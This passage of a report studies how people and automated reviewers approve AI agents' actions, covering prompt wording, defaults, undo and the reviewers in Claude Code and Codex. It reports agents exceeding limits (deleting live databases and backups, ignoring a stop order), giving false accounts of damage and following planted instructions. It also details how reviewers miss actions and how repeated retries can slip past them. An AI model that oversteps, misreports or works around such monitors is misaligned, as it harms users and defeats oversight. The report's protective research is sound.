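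The study showed people only correct statements. In real use, a monitor would have to work out the consequence from a record of which files the agent built from which sources. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported the other six as undetermined. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. A user who trusts the ledger could therefore approve a forbidden action because its description is reassuring but wrong. The researchers want someone to test whether people notice such errors.

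### Faster checking, with more confidence in wrong answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Participants mostly checked finished work instead of approving the next action, but like people approving actions, they had to find the one fact that mattered in a long record.

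In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text cited evidence for the answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The summaries came with different tasks, so these rates aren't a fair ranking. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

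The third study built on the specification. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
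| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Average confidence (1–7) when people missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* measures a difference in units of standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. All three estimates are rough because there were so few people, and the intervals for accuracy and time include zero.

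The published averages also imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They made two more correct judgments with the new display because they rejected fewer right answers. So they caught the same number of errors, somewhat faster, and were more confident about the ones they missed.

Part of that confidence may come from how the researchers made the new display. They wrote its contents by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement, so the mistake looked to participants like a verified result.

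### The agent's own explanation

There is also a good case for letting the agent explain in the prompt why it wants to take an action. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and an explanation can show how an unfamiliar command fits. It can also reveal a misunderstanding. If the agent writes "deleting your unused local copies" beside a command aimed at the team's server, a developer who reads both can see that they don't match.

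But explanations can persuade people when they shouldn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired. In half the rounds, participants knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't. People decided alone first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Their final decision agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when the reasoning was long. Knowing the personality fit raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when people saw no reasoning, but by 16.2 when they saw brief reasoning and 15.0 when it was long.

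These effects are small, and when people had no information the AI lacked, following it more often made them slightly more accurate. But a developer approving an agent's action usually knows something the agent doesn't, namely what they meant by "clean up old branches". Shortening the explanation may not help, since the brief reasoning persuaded people about as much as the long version.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions in total. Evaluators with AI recommendations made better decisions than those without. Adding a written rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

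Neither experiment concerned agents' actions, but Caper's automated reviewer showed a similar pattern. One of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm when the reviewer was given only the command and the observed effects, compared with eight when it was also given the whole conversation. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this is weak evidence that context can make a harmful effect seem acceptable.

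An agent's explanation can mislead the user even when the agent believes it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how agents respond to web pages designed to manipulate people. One agent, asked to subscribe to a content creator, agreed to personalized advertising because a trick question had led it to believe this was necessary. If it had asked the user first, it would probably have given that as its reason. People who supervised such agents avoided more of the manipulative designs, but supervising also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

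Agents can also be wrong about what they have already done. In the file-damage reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account. If an attacker's planted instructions control what an agent does, they may also control how it explains itself. In the invoice example, the agent could truthfully describe `report.csv` as "the report for the auditor", which would make the request easier to approve but no safer.

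In the practitioner survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking. But people with general doubts still don't know which sentence to check, and developers still take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Writing the prompt from recorded facts

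A safer approach is for the host application to write the main text of the prompt from facts it has recorded or checked itself. It already holds the exact tool call and the user's original message. For common actions, it can look up the rest without asking the agent. A prompt for the branch deletion might contain:

| Part of the prompt | Text | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Clean up old branches" | The user's message, word for word |
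| The action | Delete these 11 branches from the team's server | The tool call that will run |
| The effect | Two branches contain a colleague's unmerged work | A read-only check of the server |
| What is unknown | Whether the colleague has another copy | The host, which can't check other people's machines |
| The agent's reason | "These branches look inactive" | The agent, labeled as its own claim |

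Few people read the whole prompt, so it matters who writes the most prominent line. In the practitioner survey, 31.8% said they checked the file named in a request, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. If the agent writes the title, it controls much of what those people judge. The interface could put the agent's reason below the facts, or show it only when the user asks.

The host then has to run exactly what the user approved. The approval should no longer count if the agent changes the command after the user has read the prompt, or if the situation changes. For example, a colleague might add work to one of the branches before the user responds, so the host should check just before the deletion that the branches still contain what the prompt described, and ask again if they don't.

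Recorded facts have limits too, because someone has to decide which facts to look up for each type of action, and an agent can write a script nobody anticipated. The host should then show that it can't determine the script's effect, since a user may otherwise take a missing warning as a sign of safety. A prompt could also list so many true facts that the important one is hard to find, as happened with the aquarium price.

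The host cannot determine what the developer meant by "clean up", however much information is recorded, but quoting the request beside the effect makes the two easier to compare. None of this helps a developer who presses Enter without reading the prompt.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether approval prompts should use the agent's words or the host's. An experiment could show all participants the same recorded facts about each pending action and show half of them the agent's explanation as well. Some explanations would need to be wrong so that researchers could compare how often correct explanations prevent wrongful denials with how often wrong ones lead to unsafe approvals.

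## Defaults that fail safe, and actions that can be undone

Even a well-written approval prompt sometimes gets no real answer. The developer may press Enter without reading it or be in a meeting when it appears, and an automated reviewer may crash. The designer has to decide in advance what happens in these cases.

A fail-safe default is the least harmful outcome, chosen in advance for when nobody makes a valid decision. In computer security, that outcome is usually refusal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it, instead of granting access unless a rule forbids it, because people are then more likely to notice errors in the rules. If someone leaves a harmless action off a list of permitted actions, a user soon complains and the list gets fixed, but a dangerous action left off a list of forbidden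 ones will run, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Claude Code's automated reviewer fails safe when it can't determine what a command would delete. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"`, which deletes a whole folder, if nothing in the conversation it sees shows which folder `$DIR` stands for. The block clears when the user names the exact path or the agent writes it into the command. This adds one step, but someone can then judge the new request.

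A system fails open if an action goes ahead when a safeguard doesn't work. Claude Code can fail open because, by default, it can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a standing rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A system can also continue in a reduced mode. For example, an agent that has lost contact with its reviewer could keep reading files and drafting changes, but not run commands that alter anything.

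Refusal isn't always the safe outcome. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which people can open from the inside but not from the outside. A door that locked in both directions during a power cut would protect the goods but trap customers inside.

### Three defaults in one interface

An approval interface has a default answer for people who don't read, another for people who don't respond, and a starting mode for people who never open the settings. A designer can get one of these right and the others wrong.

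| Default | When it matters | Risky choice for the branch deletion | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected button | The developer presses Enter by reflex | "Allow" | Neither button |
| No answer | The developer is away | Delete after a minute | Keep the request on hold |
| Starting mode | The developer is new to the product | Run everything without review | Review every deletion on the server |

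People often stay with a default. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose with no default. So many people who didn't opt in would apparently have agreed if there had been no default. Jachimowicz and colleagues later pooled 58 studies of defaults in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of about 0.68 standard deviations, although the size varied a lot between studies.

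People make many of those decisions only once, but a developer who answers 200 prompts a day soon learns which key does what. If they press Enter by reflex on 60 of the 200, and Enter means "deny", this blocks any dangerous actions among the 60 but also about 59 safe ones. The developer will probably soon learn to press a different key by reflex. Preselecting "deny" therefore works best for rare prompts. Ignoring the keyboard for the first second also helps, as Firefox does with the buttons on some security dialogs, so that an Enter meant for another window doesn't approve anything.

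The starting mode affects more actions than any single button because it determines whether there are prompts at all. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, and the automated reviewer checks actions. If auto mode isn't available, they start in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user about most actions. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, but in those runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance.

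Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automated reviewer did. If ordinary users do about as badly, a session that starts in Manual mode because auto mode has failed is less safe than usual, even though asking for approval seems cautious. Refusing everything would be safer still, but few people would put up with it for long.

An attacker could also publish a project whose settings file sets a permissive starting mode, so that developers who downloaded it would lose their approval prompts without choosing to. To prevent this, Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if it would start a terminal session in auto mode or with prompts bypassed.

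### When nobody answers

In the branch deletion, the system can safely block the action if the developer doesn't answer, because old branches can wait until the developer comes back. But the agent should still be able to tell silence from a refusal. It should give up on an action that is refused, but it can reasonably ask again later if it gets no answer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex doesn't count a review that times out as a denial, and it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code also blocks an action when its reviewer returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

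Stopping is more dangerous in the middle of a database migration. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It has set the website to save new orders there, but the website still reads from the old one. The agent requests approval for the next step, but the developer has gone home. All evening, customers place orders and then can't find them. Reversing the last step would be safer than stopping, but nobody has approved that either.

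The agent should therefore get approval for the whole sequence before it starts, including what to do if something interrupts it. Databases can also group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction that stays open while a person decides can lock other users out of the same records, so the system should cancel the changes if the person doesn't answer within a short time.

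With a time-critical repair, waiting is what does the harm. Suppose a bad software release has stopped customers from logging in at 3 a.m., and the agent proposes to restore the previous version. Let *c* be the cost of the outage per minute, *W* the expected wait for an answer in minutes, *p* the chance that the repair is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is. Going ahead without an answer is better when:

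*c* × *W* > *p* × *L*

If the outage costs $200 a minute and the engineer on call will wake up in an hour, waiting costs $12,000. If the repair has a 5% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, going ahead costs $2,500 on average. But the agent shouldn't estimate these numbers itself, because it might misjudge an emergency, or an attacker might fake one. The team could instead approve one specific repair in advance and allow it only when a separate monitoring system has raised an alarm.

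An agent that needs an answer while the user is asleep can queue the request and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. But if a hotel reservation expires before the user wakes up, not answering has the same effect as refusing. The agent needs to look for such deadlines early and ask before the user goes to bed.

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed that waiting for a person's confirmation can cause harm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in requests, and some answers came late. Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street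 with their hazard lights flashing. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution", according to IoT Insider. On an ordinary day, a car that waits a few seconds for an answer is probably safer than one that guesses, but during the blackout, standing still was dangerous. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, Smart Cities Dive reported, and later began updating the software to give cars more information about regional outages.

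Part of the trouble was that one cause produced many requests at once. In a hypothetical case, ten people who each answer two requests a minute can handle 1,200 an hour. If 1,800 arrive in an hour, 600 will still be waiting at the end, and the next one to arrive will wait half an hour. A company whose agents all rely on the same service could see a similar spike when that service fails. Designers should therefore expect unanswered requests to be most common when something has already gone wrong.

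| Interrupted process | If it simply stops | A safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old branches | Little changes | Leave the branches and ask again later |
| Moving orders to a new database | Customers can't find their orders | Return to the last complete state |
| Repairing an outage | Customers stay locked out | Run the one repair that the team approved in advance |
| Driving past a dark signal | The car blocks the road | Pull over and park |

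### Repeated refusals and the return to a person

When Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic chose this design so that a mistaken block would require only one retry instead of ending a long task. OpenAI found that in its own use of Codex, the agent reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

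An agent that keeps trying may eventually propose something dangerous that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer stops 89% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent, the agent has a 30% chance of getting one through before it has been blocked three times, and a 90% chance before it has been blocked twenty times. This probably exaggerates the risk, because a reviewer that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one for the same reason. It is still a good argument for limiting how many refusals an agent can receive before it is stopped.

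Claude Code returns to asking the user after automated review blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the user approves the action, automated review resumes. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Claude Code originally ended the process at these limits when there was no user to ask. According to its current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending an overnight job, but it also lets an agent working alone keep making attempts after the twentieth block.

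The best argument for handing the decision back to a person at that point is that the person may have information the reviewer lacks. Mistaken blocks probably aren't spread evenly. If they were, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty of them at the 0.4% rate of wrongful denials that Anthropic measured. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer is missing information about the user's systems, which the user can supply.

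But the person now has to judge the actions that the reviewer blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked, so they caught about 15%. A fallback prompt might get more attention, because it is rare and the interface can show that the reviewer has just refused three times. But rarity alone may not help much, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

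The alternative to asking for approval is to stop the task until the user has time to look into it. Suppose an unwanted action costs $2,000 and stopping a harmless task costs $50, or half an hour of a developer's time. If reviewers catch 15% of dangerous actions, asking is cheaper than stopping only when fewer than about 3% of the actions that reach them are dangerous. If they catch 75%, the threshold rises to about 9%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it surely differs between a project that the reviewer doesn't understand and one where an attacker has planted instructions. For an action that could destroy a live database, the threshold would be far lower, so stopping is the better default.

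### Undoing an action instead of confirming it

Confirmation prompts take up the user's time on every action to catch the few unwanted ones, while undo takes time only when an action is unwanted. Undo also lets people decide after they have seen the result. A developer who overlooked the word "delete" in a command may well notice that a branch is missing.

In the earlier branch deletion example, where one deletion in 1,000 was unwanted and cost $2,000, asking had an expected cost of $0.83 with a careful reviewer and $2.05 with an inattentive one. Now suppose there is no prompt, but the server keeps deleted branches for a month. If people notice and restore 60% of the unwanted deletions, at a cost of $50 each, the expected cost is:

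(1 / 1,000) × (40% × $2,000 + 60% × $50) = $0.83

An undo feature that fails four times in ten would therefore do as well as a careful reviewer and much better than an inattentive one (ignoring the cost of storage).

The simplest form of undo is a delay. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, so a user can cancel it before it leaves. Recoverable deletion keeps data for a while after it appears to be gone. GitHub lets owners restore most deleted repositories within 90 days. A snapshot records the state of a system so that it can be restored later, and staging keeps changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

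*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that combines staging with snapshots. The agent works as if it were changing the user's files, but YoloFS stores every change elsewhere. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits or discards the changes, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they were still in staging, where a user could reject them.

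Many developers already use Git to undo an agent's changes, but Git tracks only the files they choose, and they often exclude large files and files with passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

Staging still requires approval, because the user has to commit the changes. A user who commits without looking gets the same damage, only later. Reviewing the effects once is easier than answering 200 separate prompts about commands, but a long session might change hundreds of files. The system could keep the old versions for a few weeks after the commit, so that an inattentive user could still undo the changes.

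### What users could see, stop and undo

Undo helps only if someone notices the problem in time and there is still a way to recover. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often these and other conditions failed in publicly reported incidents. The researchers searched two public databases with a combined 3,754 records, checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources, and kept 695 incidents in which an agent caused harm while interacting with people. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, five of which concern what people could see, stop or undo.

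The researchers also distinguished low autonomy, where the user took part in each step, from high autonomy, where the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. Most uses of approval prompts therefore fall under high autonomy.

| What people couldn't do | Incidents | At high autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos |
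| Pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze |
| Stop a visible failure in time | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Regain control by intervening | 42 | 17 | OpenClaw kept deleting a user's email after she told it to stop |
| Undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 | An agent removed someone from a gym's waitlist and couldn't restore their place |

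An incident can appear in more than one row. The counts don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use, because the databases contain only what people reported publicly, and people rarely report a mistake that was easily reversed. The incidents go back to 2016, and 453 of the 695 involved systems with low autonomy. Many of those were chatbots that gave false information, not agents that changed files. But the individual cases show how a stop button or an undo feature can fail.

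An AI agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to have saved it. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also let it delete the database, and it deleted the backups as well. If deletions had taken effect only after a day, and the token couldn't shorten that delay, the company would have had time to cancel them. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't just add undo to the interface afterward, because an action can be reversed only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it.

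An agent can also bypass an undo feature that works well for people. One user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and the agent deleted everything on a drive partition. The command skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. To protect against this, the host or the operating system has to intercept deletions and keep copies, whichever command the agent uses.

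In the waitlist case, the agent was testing what it could do with the gym's booking system when it removed another member. The user couldn't reverse this from their own screen, and the member who lost their place wasn't part of the conversation and had no interface for objecting. Shared systems therefore need a built-in undo that the affected person or an administrator can use.

Nobody can undo a leak. In another of the incidents, a request worded like routine administration led a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make customers' records secret again. YoloFS therefore asks before an agent reads a protected file, instead of relying on staging.

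People also discover some harm too late to undo it. In the file-damage reports that recorded when users noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware when a security researcher described the problem. The real share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. A 30-second delay helps someone who sees the wrong address just after sending an email, but not someone who discovers a month later that an agent has been overwriting old invoices.

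A shop may refund a payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. An attacker tricked one trading agent into sending 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, and nobody saw the queued instructions until the money had gone. A delay would have helped only if someone had been watching the queue, because a delayed payment goes through unless somebody cancels it. Letting a payment go through by default is sensible for a $35 ride to the airport, but a large transfer to an account the user has never paid before should wait until the user approves it.

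## Adding a second reviewer, human or automated

A large transfer could require approval from a second person as well as the user. Banks, hospitals and software teams use second reviewers for risky actions because two people seem unlikely to miss the same error. If each of two developers misses 40% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, 16% would get past both.

### When two checks are better than one

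That 16% comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which works only if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. The general rule is:

share that both miss = *m* × *n*

Here *m* is the first reviewer's miss rate, and *n* is the second reviewer's miss rate on the actions the first one missed. If those actions are no harder for the second reviewer than any others, *n* is 40% and the share of actions that gets past both reviewers is 16%. If *n* is 80%, that share is 32%.

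In an independent check, the second reviewer works from the original evidence and reaches a judgment before learning the first reviewer's answer or reasons. For the branch deletion, a colleague would look up what the branches on the server contain instead of reading the developer's note that they are "old and fine to delete" and agreeing. Independence keeps the first reviewer from influencing the second, but both can still make the same error if they misread the same screen or share a false belief about what a command does.

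A second reviewer may also make the first one less careful. Suppose a developer reviewing alone catches 75% of dangerous actions, but when two developers each know the other will also check, each catches only 50%. Even if their errors are unrelated, 25% of dangerous actions get past both, the same share that one developer reviewing alone would miss.

If either reviewer can block an action, their wrongful denials also add up. An automated reviewer that wrongly denies 0.4% of safe actions and a person who wrongly denies 5.9% could together deny about 12 of the 198 safe actions in the 200-prompt day. The person would account for nearly all of those denials.

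### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse's information steers the second. For example, asking "This is five milligrams, right?" primes a colleague to say yes.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 hospitalized children. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average,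 according to the study's abstract on IVTEAM, a website about intravenous therapy.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* reports that double-checking was associated with fewer and less serious errors when nurses chose to do it without a rule requiring it. Perhaps they asked for help when they had a real doubt, so the second nurse had something to look for. Nobody assigned the checks at random, though, so more careful nurses may also have asked for more of them.

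*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. The study's researchers doubted that this 29% reduction mattered clinically. At 6.4 minutes per check, 1,000 checks would take about 107 hours and prevent 0.86 errors, or roughly one error for every 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because the checking time and error rates come from different hospitals, and the studies may have counted errors differently. Spending 124 hours to prevent one error could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but hardly for a vitamin.

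Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the causes of superficial checks. Research they cite suggests that each nurse may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior. Familiarity also contributes. One nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no reason to repeat a check on an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports that staff did a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check, even in a training simulation where no patients were waiting.

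This is good evidence that requiring two signatures often fails to produce two independent judgments. It is much weaker evidence about whether independent checks work, because nurses did so few of them. A company that requires two people to approve an agent's risky actions could easily end up with primed checks too, especially if the second person sees "approved by" and a senior colleague's name above the command.

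### Three people approve a $900 million mistake

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling on the case describes how this happened. Revlon was settling with a few of its lenders, and the easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, while the principal (the borrowed sum) would stay at the bank in a "wash account". The person setting up the payment had to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled "front", "fund" and "principal", but filled in only "principal".

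Citibank required three people to approve a payment of this kind. One contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that filling in the one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but so would the interest they meant to pay, and the warning didn't give an amount.

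If each of the three independently had a 10% chance of missing an error, only one error in 1,000 would get through. Here the second and third reviews added almost nothing, because both reviewers looked at the same misleading screen with the same false belief. They checked that the principal was going to the wash account, so they made a mistake rather than rubber-stamping the payment. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too.

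A better second check would have used different evidence. Someone could have calculated from the loan records that $7.8 million should leave the bank, and the software could have compared that figure with the total it was about to send, which was more than 100 times as large. Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank didn't win its case until an appeals court overturned Furman's ruling in September 2022.

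### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behavior, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

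These duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that tidies up a software project generally wouldn't. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It sets out what people must be able to do, and an approval prompt can help meet some of those requirements, but it does so poorly if people answer it by reflex.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act's introductory text says that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. The hospital studies suggest that this is a weak safeguard,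 because nobody can tell from two log entries whether the second person looked at the face or only at the first person's answer.

The duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

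Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such rules list what overseers must do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

The second reviewer can also be a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one waiting for a decision. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned."

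Showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls makes the check independent of the agent's explanations, and Anthropic has some evidence that this helps. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and the tools' output. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. However, a reviewer that can't see the tools' output can't check details that appear only there. If an agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

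The quick first check answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the slower check compares that action with more than twenty rules on what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user has authorized. Whatever the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By this standard, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. The reviewer also judges what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents.

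Anthropic has published these error rates:

| What the reviewer judged | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls (March 2026) | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real overreach from employees' sessions (March 2026) | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside the company (March 2026) | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands (August 2026) | 1,053 | Blocked 89% |

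The 17% is the most relevant figure for the branch deletion, but it represents only about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite work that others have saved.

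Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm less often in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This is consistent with the planted-command experiment, but users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He would also prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, a safeguard that doesn't depend on any reviewer.

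### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, is narrower and decides only on requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, such as running a command outside the sandbox. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, with little reasoning on each request, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They prefer a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

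| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, editing project files, or following a narrow "allow" rule | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that would need a person's approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning |
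| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of employees' tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last two rows can't show which reviewer is better, because synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognize than real ones and the two companies counted ordinary actions differently. OpenAI's 0.9% also depends on counting users' approvals as correct. If some of those users approved by reflex, some of the reviewer's refusals were right.

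The companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs, so it could tell that "job abc123" came from a list of the user's own jobs. It can also make read-only checks, although OpenAI says it rarely does. But it also reads the agent's account of its work, which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer because that account might be persuasive. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

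A user who disagrees with a refusal in Codex can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives the user's approval but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox with narrow rules instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. It also warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before the company's always-on agents act.

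### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

If an automated reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, adding a person seems likely to help. The effect can be calculated directly from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, because the company reported how the testers and the automated reviewer did on the same planted commands.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
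| Person denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone stopped 937 commands. Together with the people, it would have stopped 943, so the people added 0.6 percentage points.

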